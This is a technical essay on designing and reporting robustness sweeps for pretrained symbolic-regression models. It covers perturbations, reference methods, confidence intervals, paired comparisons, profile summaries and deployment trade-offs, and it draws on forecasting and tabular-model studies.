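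A perturbation can move inputs outside the domain of a function with logarithms or roots. If the code silently drops those points, the sample also shrinks. For the synthetic part of ERBench, Kahlmeyer and colleagues found a safe range automatically by starting from one valid point and expanding a box around it in each direction until it met invalid values. For log(5 − √(x₀² + x₁²)), the box stopped at ±4.47 in one variable and ±2.22 in the other. In a sweep, the inputs must stay inside the box at every perturbation magnitude.

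A sweep should group formulas by complexity, because a model that cannot recover a long formula from undisturbed data cannot show any further loss. Kahlmeyer and colleagues generated 200 formulas for every combination of 4 to 15 operations and one to three variables, 7,200 in all, and removed duplicates. A sweep of today's pretrained models should start with simpler formulas, perhaps in groups of 1–2, 3–4 and 5–8 operations. If the tester keeps only functions that a model recovers at the null point, the runs that select them must be separate from the runs that measure the profile. Otherwise lucky successes inflate the recovery rate at the null point and exaggerate the later drop.

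ERBench also excludes formulas that a linear fit already matches with an R² above 0.999. The filter is sensible, but in a sweep, whether a formula passes can depend on the magnitude of the perturbation. The function x² passes on a symmetric range but would fail after a shift of a little over four domain widths. Reporting the R² of the best linear fit at each magnitude shows where a formula crosses the threshold.

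### Reference methods

A drop in recovery counts against a model only if the data still determine the formula. Two reference methods can bracket what the data allow. The search program PySR gives a lower bound, because any dataset from which it recovers the formula contained enough information. For the upper bound, the tester fits the constants of the true form and of a few rivals, such as a line and a cubic, and chooses among them with a penalty for extra constants. If this procedure rejects the true form despite being given it, other methods can hardly be expected to find it. For x² on inputs from 95 to 105 with 10% noise in the RMS unit, the procedure would usually choose the line from 100 points.

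The true form always fits exact data perfectly, so the upper bound is 100%. The search program is then the only informative reference, so its weaknesses matter. Kahlmeyer and colleagues compared PySR with UDFS, a program that enumerates short formulas, on 40 physics formulas. UDFS recovered all of them from as few as 5 points per variable, while PySR recovered 96.5% with 5 points and needed 80 to reach 100%. UDFS is therefore the better reference for short formulas without noise, but it is much slower.

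Polynomial regression is a useful third reference that takes little compute. In the SRBench tests by Voigt and colleagues, it recovered 13% of the formulas whether the data came from inside or outside the pretraining domains. NeSymReS, a pretrained transformer, recovered 4% outside its domain. The comparison is also a reason to include test functions that are not polynomials.

ImageNet-C also uses a reference, but to make scores on different corruptions easier to average. Hendrycks and Dietterich divide each model's errors on a corruption by those of AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, because some corruptions, such as fog, hide more of an image than others, such as a change in brightness. This does not show whether the damaged images still contain enough information. Dividing recovery rates by a reference would also work badly, because the quotient is meaningless when the reference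 recovers almost nothing. Plotting the references' recovery rates beside the model's avoids this problem.

### What the sweep costs

The basic cost of a sweep is a product:

12 functions × 4 perturbations × 9 magnitudes × 50 trials = 21,600 runs per model.

The four perturbations can share one null point, which reduces the settings per function from 36 to 33. Adding one joint setting for each of the six pairs brings the total to 39 settings and 23,400 runs. If each joint setting uses magnitudes already in the sweep, the other three cells of its two-by-two table need no extra runs. A full grid of all four perturbations would need 9⁴ = 6,561 settings and about 3.9 million runs.

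The references can take longer to run than the models. Voigt and colleagues report average times per formula for several programs, and SymFormer's developers report 53 seconds. The table shows these times multiplied by the number of runs, assuming sequential runs.

| Program | Seconds per formula | 23,400 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Voigt and colleagues' largest transformer, graphics processor | 0.32 | 2 hours |
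| PySR | 3.82 | 25 hours |
| SymFormer | 53 | 14 days |
| UDFS | 61.1 | 17 days |

The runs are independent, so several machines can share them. A tester can also run PySR in every setting and UDFS only where PySR's recovery falls. If there are still too many runs, the tester can use fewer functions in the joint settings. Dropping the magnitudes near the null point would be worse, because the collapses reported in published results begin there.

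### How the design differs from ERBench

ERBench covers six properties: the number of variables, formula complexity, the number of points, the domain, noise and the sampling distribution. Kahlmeyer and colleagues choose each synthetic formula's domain so that the formula is defined throughout it, without reference to any model's pretraining domain. This suits a public ranking, where search programs and pretrained models have to be tested on the same problems. But if a pretrained model fails on such a problem, the result alone does not show whether the location, width or arrangement of the points caused the failure.

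ERBench's public formulas can also be used to test one property at a time. As an example, Kahlmeyer and colleagues ran PySR on physics formulas and varied complexity, sampling distribution, noise and the number of points. Recovery was nearly perfect for formulas with up to three operators and close to zero above 13. It was up to about 10% higher with uniform points than with the mixture of clusters that E2E's developers introduced. More noise lowered recovery steadily, and more points raised it. They did not vary the domain, to which the pretrained models are highly sensitive.

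The four perturbations cover every data property on ERBench's list except the number of points. A sweep should hold that number fixed, but a short extra series at the null point, with say 25, 50, 100 and 200 points, would show how much each model depends on it. This matters for comparing models because one pretrained on datasets of several hundred points may already be at a disadvantage with 100.

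## How to report recovery across magnitudes

For every magnitude in the sweep, the tester should publish the number of attempts and how many of them recovered the formula. Readers can compute rates and intervals from these counts, but they cannot get the counts back from a smoothed curve or an average.

*Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) argues for reporting whole curves in image classification, where studies often report accuracy at a single perturbation size. Its curve shows the share of images that a model classifies correctly under every perturbation up to a given size, so it cannot rise as the size increases. A recovery profile can fall and then rise again because it shows the rate at each magnitude separately, so a single point is even less informative about the rest of the profile.

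### Intervals for a recovery rate

Voigt and colleagues plot the mean of 50 trials on x² with a shaded band of one standard deviation. If this is the standard deviation of the individual outcomes, the band gives no information beyond the mean, because the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)) when a share p of the trials succeed. At a recovery rate of 50%, the band runs from 0% to 100%, whether the tester ran 50 trials or 50,000.

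A confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit the counts reasonably well, and it narrows as trials accumulate. The textbook version divides the standard deviation by √n to get the standard error, then extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the observed rate. This works well for 25 successes in 50. But with 0 successes in 50 the standard error is zero, so the interval shrinks to a single point at zero, even though 50 failures don't prove that the model never succeeds.

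The Wilson interval avoids this by computing the standard error from each candidate rate instead of the observed one. It keeps every rate p that lies within 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n) of the observed rate. For k successes in n attempts, its ends are

(k + 1.92 ± 1.96 · √(k(n − k)/n + 0.96)) / (n + 3.84).

| Successes in 50 | Standard-deviation band | Textbook 95% interval | Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
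| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 0% | 0% to 7% |
| 25 | 0% to 100% | 36% to 64% | 37% to 63% |
| 48 | 76% to 116% | 91% to 101% | 87% to 99% |

A model with a true success rate of 7% would fail 50 times in a row almost 3% of the time, so 50 failures cannot rule that rate out.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends the textbook interval for tests of language models. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues against it for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. In that paper's simulations with 100 questions, the textbook 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, while the Wilson interval stayed close to its stated level even with small samples. A sweep with 50 trials per magnitude is well below a few hundred, and the Wilson interval takes one line of Python with SciPy.

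### One formula or many

Fifty trials on x² measure how reliably a model recovers x² from different samples of points, but not how reliably it recovers sin x. A claim about formulas in general also carries uncertainty from the choice of formulas, which more trials on the same formulas do not reduce.

Suppose a sweep covers 12 functions with 50 trials each, and 300 of the 600 attempts at some magnitude succeed. The Wilson interval for 300 of 600 is 46% to 54%. But the attempts are not independent, because a model that recovers x² once will usually recover it again. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, corrects for such grouping by dividing the number of attempts by the design effect,

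1 + ρ(B − 1),

where B is the number of trials per formula and ρ is the share of the total variance that lies between formulas. If the formulas' true recovery rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, ρ is 1/3 and the design effect is 17.3. The 600 attempts are then worth about 35 independent ones. A further correction for having only 12 groups lowers this to 27, and the interval widens to 32% to 68%.

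The effect is also large in practice. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that allowing for this grouping made the standard error three times as large.

With the same spread of recovery rates, Miller's variance formula shows how best to divide 600 runs:

| Formulas | Trials on each | Standard error of the overall rate |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 50 | 8.5 points |
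| 60 | 10 | 4.1 points |
| 600 | 1 | 2.0 points |

A tester who wants an overall rate should therefore add formulas. Repeated trials are worthwhile when the aim is a separate profile for each formula. All these intervals also assume that the formulas are a random sample from a larger population. That assumption fails for a dozen formulas chosen by hand, so the interval is only a rough guide to the rate on other formulas.

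ERBench's comparison of UDFS and PySR on 40 formulas mixes the two kinds of uncertainty. Kahlmeyer and colleagues report UDFS's recovery rate as 1.0 ± 0.0, the mean and standard deviation over five datasets. If all 200 attempts were independent, the Wilson interval would be 98% to 100%. If the five attempts at each formula always agreed, there would be only 40 independent results, and the interval would be 91% to 100%. They report PySR's rate with the fewest points as 0.965 ± 0.05, a range that extends past 100%.

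Resampling by formula is a more convenient way to get intervals for a whole profile than an analytic calculation. The tester draws 12 formulas from the 12 with replacement, so some can appear more than once and others not at all. For each formula drawn, the tester includes its trials at every magnitude. The tester then recomputes the profile, repeats the draw 2,000 times, and takes the middle 95% of the results for each quantity as its interval.

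This procedure is a cluster bootstrap. A hierarchical bootstrap also redraws the trials within each formula. Anglin compared the two on simulated data with 20 groups of about 30 observations, adding an artificial group with one success and one failure to stabilize the results. The hierarchical intervals contained the true rate 94.7% of the time and the cluster intervals 91.7%. With about three observations per group, the hierarchical intervals were wider than necessary. Fifty trials per formula is closer to 30 than to three, so the hierarchical version is the better choice here, though it is still approximate with only 12 formulas. Among the methods Bowyer and colleagues tried on small grouped samples, only a Bayesian model of the groups reached the stated coverage.

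### Comparing two models on the same data

When two models receive the same 50 datasets, the tester should compare them dataset by dataset. Suppose model A recovers the formula from 30 datasets and model B from 22, as follows (the numbers are invented):

| | B recovers | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A recovers | 20 | 10 |
| A fails | 2 | 18 |

If the two rates came from separate datasets, the difference of 16 points would have a standard error of about 10 and could easily be due to chance. McNemar's test uses only the 12 datasets on which the models disagree. If the models were equally good, each disagreement would be equally likely to favor A or B, and the probability of a split at least as uneven as 10 to 2 would be 0.039. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), which compares language models on Yiddish, describes this version, called the exact test. With many disagreements, a chi-squared approximation is good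 enough, and *evalci* (2026), a Python library for such comparisons, switches to it at 25.

The same totals of 30 and 22 could come from 18 disagreements in A's favor and 10 in B's. The probability is then 0.19, so there is little evidence that A is better. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) concludes that testers must keep the result of every item, because they cannot reconstruct a paired comparison from two averages.

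The test can also compare one model at two magnitudes, provided both use the same base points. If a perturbation turns five successes into failures and no failures into successes, the probability is 0.063. With six such losses, it is 0.031.

A full sweep allows many such tests. With 33 settings per function, two equally good models would have about an 80% chance of differing at the 5% level in at least one setting if the tests were independent. Dividing the 5% by 33 guards against this, but with 50 trials a difference then needs at least 11 disagreements, even if they all favor the same model. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, treats the related problem of ranking several models at once and also calls for pairing and a correction for the number of comparisons. A tester can avoid most of this problem by choosing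 one comparison in advance, such as the difference in area under two profiles. If the comparison covers several formulas, resampling by formula should replace McNemar's test, which assumes independent trials.

### Peak, half-widths and area

A few numbers can summarize a profile. The table gives an invented profile for input scaling on the logarithmic axis, where ε = 0.3 doubles the inputs and ε = −0.3 halves them. Each magnitude has 50 trials.

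| ε | Successes | Recovery rate | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 10 | 0.20 | 0.11 to 0.33 |
| −0.2 | 30 | 0.60 | 0.46 to 0.72 |
| −0.1 | 38 | 0.76 | 0.63 to 0.86 |
| −0.05 | 39 | 0.78 | 0.65 to 0.87 |
| 0 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.67 to 0.89 |
| 0.05 | 30 | 0.60 | 0.46 to 0.72 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.20 | 0.11 to 0.33 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 0.08 | 0.03 to 0.19 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 to 0.07 |

The peak is the highest recovery rate, here 0.80 at ε = 0. The highest of several noisy rates tends to overstate the true maximum, so the rate at the null point is a safer reference when the top of a profile is flat.

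The half-widths are the distances from the null point to the magnitudes at which recovery falls to half its peak, here 0.40. On the left, recovery drops from 0.60 at −0.2 to 0.20 at −0.4, and a straight line between these points crosses 0.40 at −0.3. On the right, the crossing is halfway between 0.05 and 0.1. The left half-width is 0.30 and the right one is 0.075, so recovery falls to half its peak when the inputs shrink by 50% or grow by 19%.

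Dividing the left half-width by the right gives an asymmetry ratio of 4, compared with 1 for a symmetric profile. The ratio depends on the axis. Measured as changes in the multiplier, the same half-widths are 0.50 and 0.19, and the ratio is 2.6. The ratio of 4 is also imprecise, because the left crossing could be anywhere between 0.2 and 0.4 and the right one between 0.05 and 0.1. Even without chance variation, the ratio could therefore be anywhere from 2 to 8. Testing more magnitudes near the two crossings would narrow this range.

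Some profiles have no measurable half-width on one side. If recovery never falls to half the peak within the range tested, the tester can report only that the half-width exceeds that range. A noise sweep has only a right half-width. An erratic profile may cross the halfway level several times. The first crossing is then the natural choice, but the reader also needs to see the curve.

The area under the curve combines all magnitudes. For each pair of neighboring magnitudes, the tester multiplies the distance between them by the average of their recovery rates, then adds up the results. The invented profile has an area of 0.303. Dividing by the width of the range, 0.8, gives an average recovery of 0.38. Averaging the nine rates directly would give a higher figure, 0.45, because the magnitudes are concentrated near the null point, where recovery is highest.

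A report of the area must also give the range of magnitudes. The same profile averages 0.54 when the sweep covers −0.2 to 0.2 instead of −0.4 to 0.4, so a tester could improve a model's score by narrowing the sweep.

*ContextShift* (2026), a benchmark for programs that locate objects in images, also divides the area by performance on undisturbed data. Dividing 0.38 by the peak of 0.80 gives 0.47. A model that recovered half as many formulas at every magnitude would get the same score.

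### Equal areas, different decisions

*Beyond Binary Success* (2026) uses the area to compare programs that control robots, at four levels of disturbance. It states that the area distinguishes a program that declines gradually and then collapses from one that drops early and then holds steady. This isn't true in general, as two invented recovery profiles show:

| Model | ε = 0 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.3 | Average from area |
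|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.617 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.617 |

A is the better choice for a user whose inputs never exceed the familiar range by more than about 50%, but B is better if the inputs may be twice as large, because A then recovers nothing. The half-width distinguishes the two models, while the peak and the area do not. A falls to half its peak at ε = 0.225, and B stays above half its peak throughout.

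### Absolute and relative loss

The absolute loss is the undisturbed recovery rate minus the disturbed one. The relative loss is this difference divided by the undisturbed rate. *Positional Encodings Anchor Spatial Structure in Vision Transformers* (Mannes, 2026) uses the relative loss in accuracy as a "Fragility Score" for image models. The benchmark results of Voigt and colleagues show how far the two measures can diverge when the data move outside the pretraining domain.

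| Program | Recovery inside | Recovery outside | Absolute loss | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeSymReS | 0.31 | 0.04 | 0.27 | 87% |
| SymFormer | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 100% |
| TF4SR | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 100% |
| E2E | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | undefined |
| PySR | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 11% |

By absolute loss, TF4SR and E2E look more robust than PySR, but only because they recovered very few formulas inside the domain. Relative loss corrects this for TF4SR, which loses 100%, although that figure is based on about six recovered formulas out of 144. Relative loss can also make a weak model look robust. A model that recovered 4% of the formulas both inside and outside the domain would have a relative loss of zero and rank above PySR, which recovers ten times as many outside.

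*CHAOS* (2025), a benchmark for models that read charts, merges relative and absolute degradation into one score, so models with quite different undisturbed and disturbed accuracies can get the same score. Reporting the two accuracies side by side avoids this and takes no more space than a score and its definition.

### Time-series models under faults

Forecasting studies usually measure error, where lower is better, and a ratio of errors penalizes the model with the better baseline. *TS-Fault* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 forecasting models on six datasets about energy, electricity load and weather. The study altered the history each model reads but not the future it has to predict. It used four kinds of fault, each at five levels of difficulty: a brief event with distorted timing, a broken relationship between variables, a change of regime with missing readings, and a sensor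 failure that spreads to other variables.

| Model | Clean error | Error under faults | Increase | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-BEATS | 0.449 | 21.59 | 21.14 | 54.6 |
| FEDformer | 1.072 | 24.29 | 23.22 | 22.6 |
| TimesFM | 0.516 | 162.7 | 162.2 | 555.2 |
| Chronos | 0.613 | 165.6 | 165.0 | 512.5 |
| Moirai | 0.682 | 153.1 | 152.4 | 365.6 |
| Naive method | 1.238 | 129.5 | 128.3 | 105.7 |
| LSTM | 0.733 | 0.780 | 0.047 | 1.07 |

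The errors are mean squared errors. The last column averages the ratios from the six datasets, so it differs from the quotient of the two averages.

N-BEATS has a lower error than FEDformer both on clean data and under faults, and its error increases less under faults. Its ratio of error under faults to clean error is still more than twice FEDformer's, because its clean error is so small. This is why Zhao and colleagues report both measures.

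TimesFM, Chronos and Moirai are foundation models, pretrained on large collections of time series and used without changing their weights. They are the three worst of the 21 models by both increase in error and ratio, so a small error on clean data cannot explain the result. By mean squared error on clean data, TimesFM ranks second, Chronos 11th and Moirai 13th, so only TimesFM fits Zhao and colleagues' description of all three as top-tier.

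The conclusion also depends on how the results are averaged, because a few extreme cases dominate the means. Ranked by median relative increase, iTransformer comes last, TimesFM 18th, Chronos 17th and Moirai only 10th.

The foundation models' poor scores under the severe faults may partly reflect how closely they follow their input. In the regime-change test, the altered history follows a new trend while the target follows the old one, a case of kept targets, so a model that correctly continues the history it was given gets a large error. Even the naive method, which involves no learning, becomes about a hundred times worse. The LSTM, an older kind of neural network, hardly changes, perhaps because its forecasts depend less on the recent level of the series.

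Zhao and colleagues also found that models with better clean accuracy tended to be less robust, with a rank correlation of −0.54. Part of this correlation is arithmetic, because they ranked robustness by the relative increase in error, which has the clean error in its denominator. If all 21 models had the same error under faults, the correlation would be −1. Within each of the two severe kinds of fault, the clean and faulted rankings were almost uncorrelated (0.03 and 0.06), so clean accuracy seems uninformative there rather than misleading.

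Averaging over the four kinds of fault hides the largest difference. Under the two milder kinds, no model's median error rose by more than 18%, but under regime change TimesFM's rose by 87,000%. Scaling, shifting, skew and noise should each have their own profile for the same reason.

### A characteristic scale for image models

*Image-Scale Robustness and Visual Recognition Performance* (Kirupakaran, 2026) reduces a model's profile to its characteristic scale, the smallest relative image size at which the model keeps a fraction τ of its undisturbed accuracy. A smaller value means greater tolerance to shrinking. Across 20 pretrained classifiers, more accurate models had smaller characteristic scales, with a correlation of −0.89. Once accuracy was known, parameter count added almost nothing to the prediction of characteristic scale.

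The characteristic scale is easy to compare across models, but it depends on τ, and the paper does not state the value it used. In the invented scaling profile, the characteristic scale would be 0.50 with τ = 0.5 and 0.75 with τ = 0.9. The measure also covers only shrinking, so it would miss the steep right side of that profile. Because it gives only a single crossing point, it does not show whether performance then collapses or declines slowly.

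Stating whether higher or lower values are better also matters. Kirupakaran calculates a model's actual scale minus the scale predicted by its accuracy, and interprets a positive difference as more tolerance than expected, but by the paper's own definition it means less tolerance. Swin-T has the largest positive difference, so it is less tolerant than its accuracy predicts, and MobileNetV2, with the largest negative difference, is more tolerant.

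Zhao and colleagues found accurate models more fragile, while Kirupakaran found them more robust. The studies used different tasks and disturbances, but they also calculated degradation differently. Zhao and colleagues divided by the clean error, which is small for an accurate forecaster and so makes its degradation look worse. Kirupakaran divided by the clean accuracy, which is high for an accurate classifier and so makes its loss look smaller. A loss of 10 points, for example, is 11% of 90 but 17% of 60. Because each measure biases the comparison toward the result its study reported, neither correlation should count as evidence about robustness until the same pattern appears in the absolute losses.

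### What to state

A published sweep should give:

- the successes and attempts at every magnitude for each function, with the outcome of every trial in a file;
- the perturbation rule, its unit and null point, and whether the tester re-evaluated or kept the targets;
- the method behind each interval, and whether the interval concerns one formula or formulas in general;
- the peak and its location, both half-widths, and the tested magnitudes on either side of each crossing;
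- the range behind any area and the threshold behind any characteristic scale;
- the undisturbed and disturbed rates beside every loss;
- the number of comparisons made, and which of them the tester chose in advance.

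## What narrow and asymmetric profiles mean for deployment

A robustness profile gives a model's recovery rate at each magnitude of a perturbation. A user deciding whether to adopt the model needs to know how often it will return the right formula on their own data, which also depends on how often each magnitude occurs in that data.

### Expected success

If a share wᵢ of the user's datasets has magnitude εᵢ, and the model recovers a fraction rᵢ of formulas at that magnitude, then

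expected success = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃ + …

The weights can come from old datasets. For input scaling, the user divides the width of each dataset's input range by the width of the undisturbed range in the sweep. The base-10 logarithm of this ratio is the dataset's ε. The table uses invented numbers to compare a model with a narrow profile and one with a wide profile.

| Input scale | Share of datasets | Narrow model | Wide model |
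|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Unchanged | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Double | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.62 |
| Four times | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Beyond the sweep | 0.05 | unknown | unknown |

The narrow model has the higher peak, but if the untested datasets count as failures, its expected success is 0.53, compared with 0.61 for the wide model. The wide model's expected success is higher even if the narrow model succeeds on every untested dataset and the wide model on none. The narrow model would have the higher expected success if more than 56% of the datasets had the familiar scale.

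Each rate comes from 50 separate trials, so the lead of about 0.08 has a standard error of about 0.04 and could be due to chance. The weights are also uncertain, because next year's datasets may not resemble last year's.

The two versions of the transformer that Voigt and colleagues trained present a choice of this kind. On SRBench, standardizing the inputs lowered recovery from 35% to 23% inside the pretraining domain but raised it from 9% to 23% outside, so it improves overall recovery if more than 46% of a user's problems lie outside. That threshold is for uniformly spread points, and it rises to 65% for Gaussian points and falls to 41% for points in mixed clusters. On uniform points, PySR beats both versions regardless of how many problems lie outside the domain.

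### Options for a narrow profile

The most cautious response is to refuse data outside an operating range. A user who needs a certain recovery rate can limit the range to values of ε where the lower end of the Wilson interval stays above that rate. In the invented scaling profile that peaks at 0.80, a requirement of 45% allows ε from −0.2 to 0.05, so the inputs may shrink by 37% but grow by only 12%.

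An automatic check can compare the smallest and largest input, the ratio of mean to standard deviation, and the numbers of points and variables with the tested values. It cannot determine the noise level from the inputs, so the user needs repeated measurements at the same input to estimate it.

Refusal is always valid, but it leaves some users without an answer. If the narrow model above handles only data at half or normal scale, it succeeds on 82% of the datasets it accepts but rejects 45% of all datasets.

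Transforming the data can bring some out-of-range inputs back into the range where the model is reliable. Suppose the inputs to y = x² run from −200 to 200 and the model is reliable from −10 to 10. Dividing the inputs by 20 and the outputs by 400 gives u = x/20 and v = y/400, which satisfy v = u². If the model returns u², substituting for u and v gives back y = x². The user can always undo this kind of rescaling because it loses no information.

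The transformed formula may still be unfamiliar to the model. On the same range, sin x becomes sin(20u), while NeSymReS drew its pretraining constants between 1 and 5. Subtracting 100 from the inputs is also reversible, but it turns x² into (u + 100)², so the model has to find a constant that the original formula did not contain.

No transformation can restore lost information. If a sensor reports every value above 50 as 50, rescaling the readings will not recover the differences between those values. If noise hides the curvature of x² between 95 and 105, stretching the curve also stretches the noise, so the curvature stays hidden.

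When the data extend past the familiar range on both sides, the user can give the model only the points inside that range. The formula stays the same, and the unused points can be used to test the answer. This works if enough points remain and every term noticeably affects the output at those points. In x² + 0.0001x⁴, the second term makes up 1% of the output at x = 10 and 20% at x = 50, so a model that receives only inputs between −10 and 10 could easily miss it.

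Retraining on a wider distribution makes sense when someone can generate data like the user's and the network has the capacity to learn from them, but it is expensive for a single user. Otte and colleagues pretrained their larger RASR model for about 71 hours on eight H200 GPUs, and their smaller one for 31 hours on four cheaper L40S GPUs.

The remaining option is search. If a search program recovers 65% of the formulas at every scale in the invented example, using it for everything except the familiar-scale data raises the overall recovery rate to 75% with the narrow model and 67% with the wide one. The fallback reverses the ranking because each model now handles only the data on which it does best, and the narrow model has the higher rate there.

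People usually try a pretrained model before a search program because it is faster. Voigt and colleagues report speed-ups of about 200 to 1,000 times, but those figures compare their smallest transformer with UDFS, the slowest search program they timed. Their largest transformer, which recovers the most formulas, is 12 times as fast as PySR on a graphics processor but only 2.4 times as fast on an ordinary processor.

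If the user tries the transformer first and runs PySR only when the answer fails a check, the average time is

transformer time + (1 − r) · PySR time,

where r is the share of answers that pass. This saves time only if r exceeds the ratio of the two times, which is 8% on the graphics processor and 41% on the ordinary one. With data from its own domain, the largest transformer recovered 49% of the physics formulas. Outside the domain, a rate near 9% saves almost nothing on a graphics processor and makes the combination about a third slower than PySR alone on an ordinary one.

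### Placing the operating point

An asymmetric profile is useful only if the model causes the asymmetry. A lopsided curve can also come from a linear scaling axis, an unmirrored skew, a function that flattens at one end, or a rule that gives negative inputs on only one side. A tester can rule these out by using a logarithmic axis, mirroring the skew and checking that a reference method does equally well on both sides. TF4SR's tolerance of enlarged inputs has not passed these checks, so its users have no good reason yet to scale their data up.

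If the asymmetry is real, the user can aim for a point on the tolerant side of the peak. In the invented scaling profile, performance drops slowly when inputs shrink and steeply when they grow. Suppose one third of the datasets have ε = −0.1, one third 0 and one third 0.1, and the user multiplies all inputs by a fixed factor before running the model. Table values between tested magnitudes are interpolated.

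| Factor | Resulting ε | Expected recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.1, 0, 0.1 | 0.59 |
| 0.89 | −0.15, −0.05, 0.05 | 0.69 |
| 0.79 | −0.2, −0.1, 0 | 0.72 |
| 0.71 | −0.25, −0.15, −0.05 | 0.65 |

Shrinking all inputs by 21% slightly lowers recovery on typical data but avoids the steep drop on the largest inputs. The best factor depends on how much the scale varies. A program that can inspect each dataset first can rescale it to the point where recovery peaks, so it doesn't need this safety margin. The margin matters when one setting must work for many datasets, for example when a chemist must choose the measurement points before knowing the results.

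### The dispute over the pretraining paradigm

Voigt and colleagues recommend pretrained models for quick first hypotheses when the data lie well inside the pretraining domain, and search programs otherwise. They argue that larger or more diverse pretraining sets probably won't close the gap and that the field needs new kinds of models. Otte and colleagues, by contrast, think the approach is sound and that pretrained models have lagged behind search on real data because of how developers trained them.

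Voigt and colleagues found that raising the number of distinct pretraining formulas from 1 million to 16 million increased recovery of physics formulas from 0.34 to 0.50, with no sign of leveling off. But they measured this only inside the pretraining domain, so the result doesn't show whether more data would help outside it. They write in their supplement that a model can be fairly general if its domain is large enough, though they did not pretrain one on a wider domain.

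Their results on diversity count against their conclusion. They pretrained two otherwise identical transformers, one on points from varied clusters and one on uniform points, and measured recovery on SRBench with uniformly drawn problem data.

| Pretraining points | Whole domain | Smaller cube inside | Cube outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied clusters | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| Uniform | 0.35 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

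On narrower ranges, models failed completely without varied sampling and performed fully with it. The choice of formulas mattered as much. When Voigt and colleagues replaced their systematically listed short formulas with randomly generated ones, recovery on the whole domain fell from 0.35 to 0.03. But outside the domain, even their best raw-input recipe reached only 0.09, which supports their advice for current models.

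They also describe the models as pattern matchers that succeed when new data resemble a memorized example. Most of the physics formulas their transformer recovered had occurred in pretraining, but common formulas also tend to be simple, which may explain why it recovered them. A cleaner comparison on synthetic formulas shows little memorization, with the largest transformer recovering 15% of the formulas it had trained on and 13% of those held out.

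The strongest evidence from Otte and colleagues is a comparison of two kinds of synthetic training data, tested on real tables. Before reinforcement learning, their small model's average error gap to the best method was 26.6% when trained on older-style data and 9.4% when trained on their own. Reinforcement learning then reduced the first gap to 18.3% and left the second almost unchanged at 9.5%, so the better data account for the whole advantage at this size.

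This supports their claim about prediction on real tables. It does not show that a better recipe preserves recovery when inputs are scaled or shifted, because they did not test a range of scales or shifts and scored fit instead of equivalence. They attribute the rival model Flash-ANSR's strong results on physics problems partly to pretraining data that resembled that benchmark, which is close to what Voigt and colleagues would predict.

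A model can still perform poorly on cases that its pretraining covered. RASR's training data included equal numbers of problems for each variable count from one to eleven. On noise-free physics formulas, it reached an R² above 0.999 in 87% of runs with up to five variables, but in only 22% with six or more. Flash-ANSR reached 70% on the problems with six or more variables, though there were only 14 of them.

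The two positions are compatible if better training widens the range in which a model works without removing its limits. Running RASR through the four sweeps with an equivalence test would show how far its range extends. Pretraining Voigt and colleagues' transformer on a domain ten times wider would directly test their doubts about data.

### Wrong formulas that fit

A pretrained model usually still returns a formula outside its operating range, and the formula may fit well, as E2E's often do. Nothing in the output shows that the model is outside its range, but the user can run several checks on the data without knowing the true formula.

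Randomly held-out points reveal overfitting, but a wrong formula can still fit them well because they come from the same range as the other points. Holding out one end of the range is a stricter test. With exact values of x² for x from 95 to 105, a line fitted to the points below x = 102 is off by at most about 8 on those points, but by 38 at x = 105. Measurement errors of 50 would hide this difference too.

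Another check is to change the units and run the model again. The user divides the inputs by 2, leaves the outputs unchanged and converts the new formula back to the original units. If the two formulas are not equivalent, at least one is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence, since the model can make the same mistake in both runs. If the model standardizes its inputs, the network receives the same numbers both times and agreement is almost guaranteed. Running the model on each half of the data and comparing the formulas avoids that problem.

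A search program such as PySR can check a pretrained model's answer because it has different weaknesses. If PySR finds a shorter formula that fits as well, there is reason to doubt the model's answer. On exact data, a short formula that matches 100 points to within rounding error is very likely correct, so the user can safely skip the search. On noisy data, the user can't confirm a formula this way, because even the correct one doesn't match the points exactly.

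### Tabular models under real shifts

Tabular models such as TabPFN return no formula to inspect. Tests of these models usually involve a shift between the labeled rows given as input and the new rows to be labeled, whereas the sweeps on x² change the labeled points themselves.

*Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues, 2026) tested nine such models on three real datasets. Each model received labeled rows from one population and predicted outcomes for new rows from that population and from a different one.

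| Task | Difference between the populations | New rows, same population | New rows, different population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter turnout | Southern states against the rest of the US | 4,694 | 23,103 |
| High blood lead in children | Household poverty | 1,476 | 11,466 |
| Repayment of home credit | Share of borrowers who repay | 278 | 6,914 |

The drop in ROC-AUC ranged from 0.003 to 0.060 over five random seeds. It was largest for blood lead and smallest for turnout. Two of the nine models required too many resources to run on turnout. Models that did better on familiar rows generally also did better on shifted rows.

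These losses are modest compared with the collapses on x², but the study is too small to show that tabular models are robust. Loza and colleagues conclude that every model degrades, although their summary includes negative gaps, meaning that some models did slightly better after a shift. With only 278 familiar rows, a ROC-AUC near 0.72 on the credit task has a standard error of at least 0.03. Repeating the run with other seeds does not reduce this error, because the test rows stay the same.

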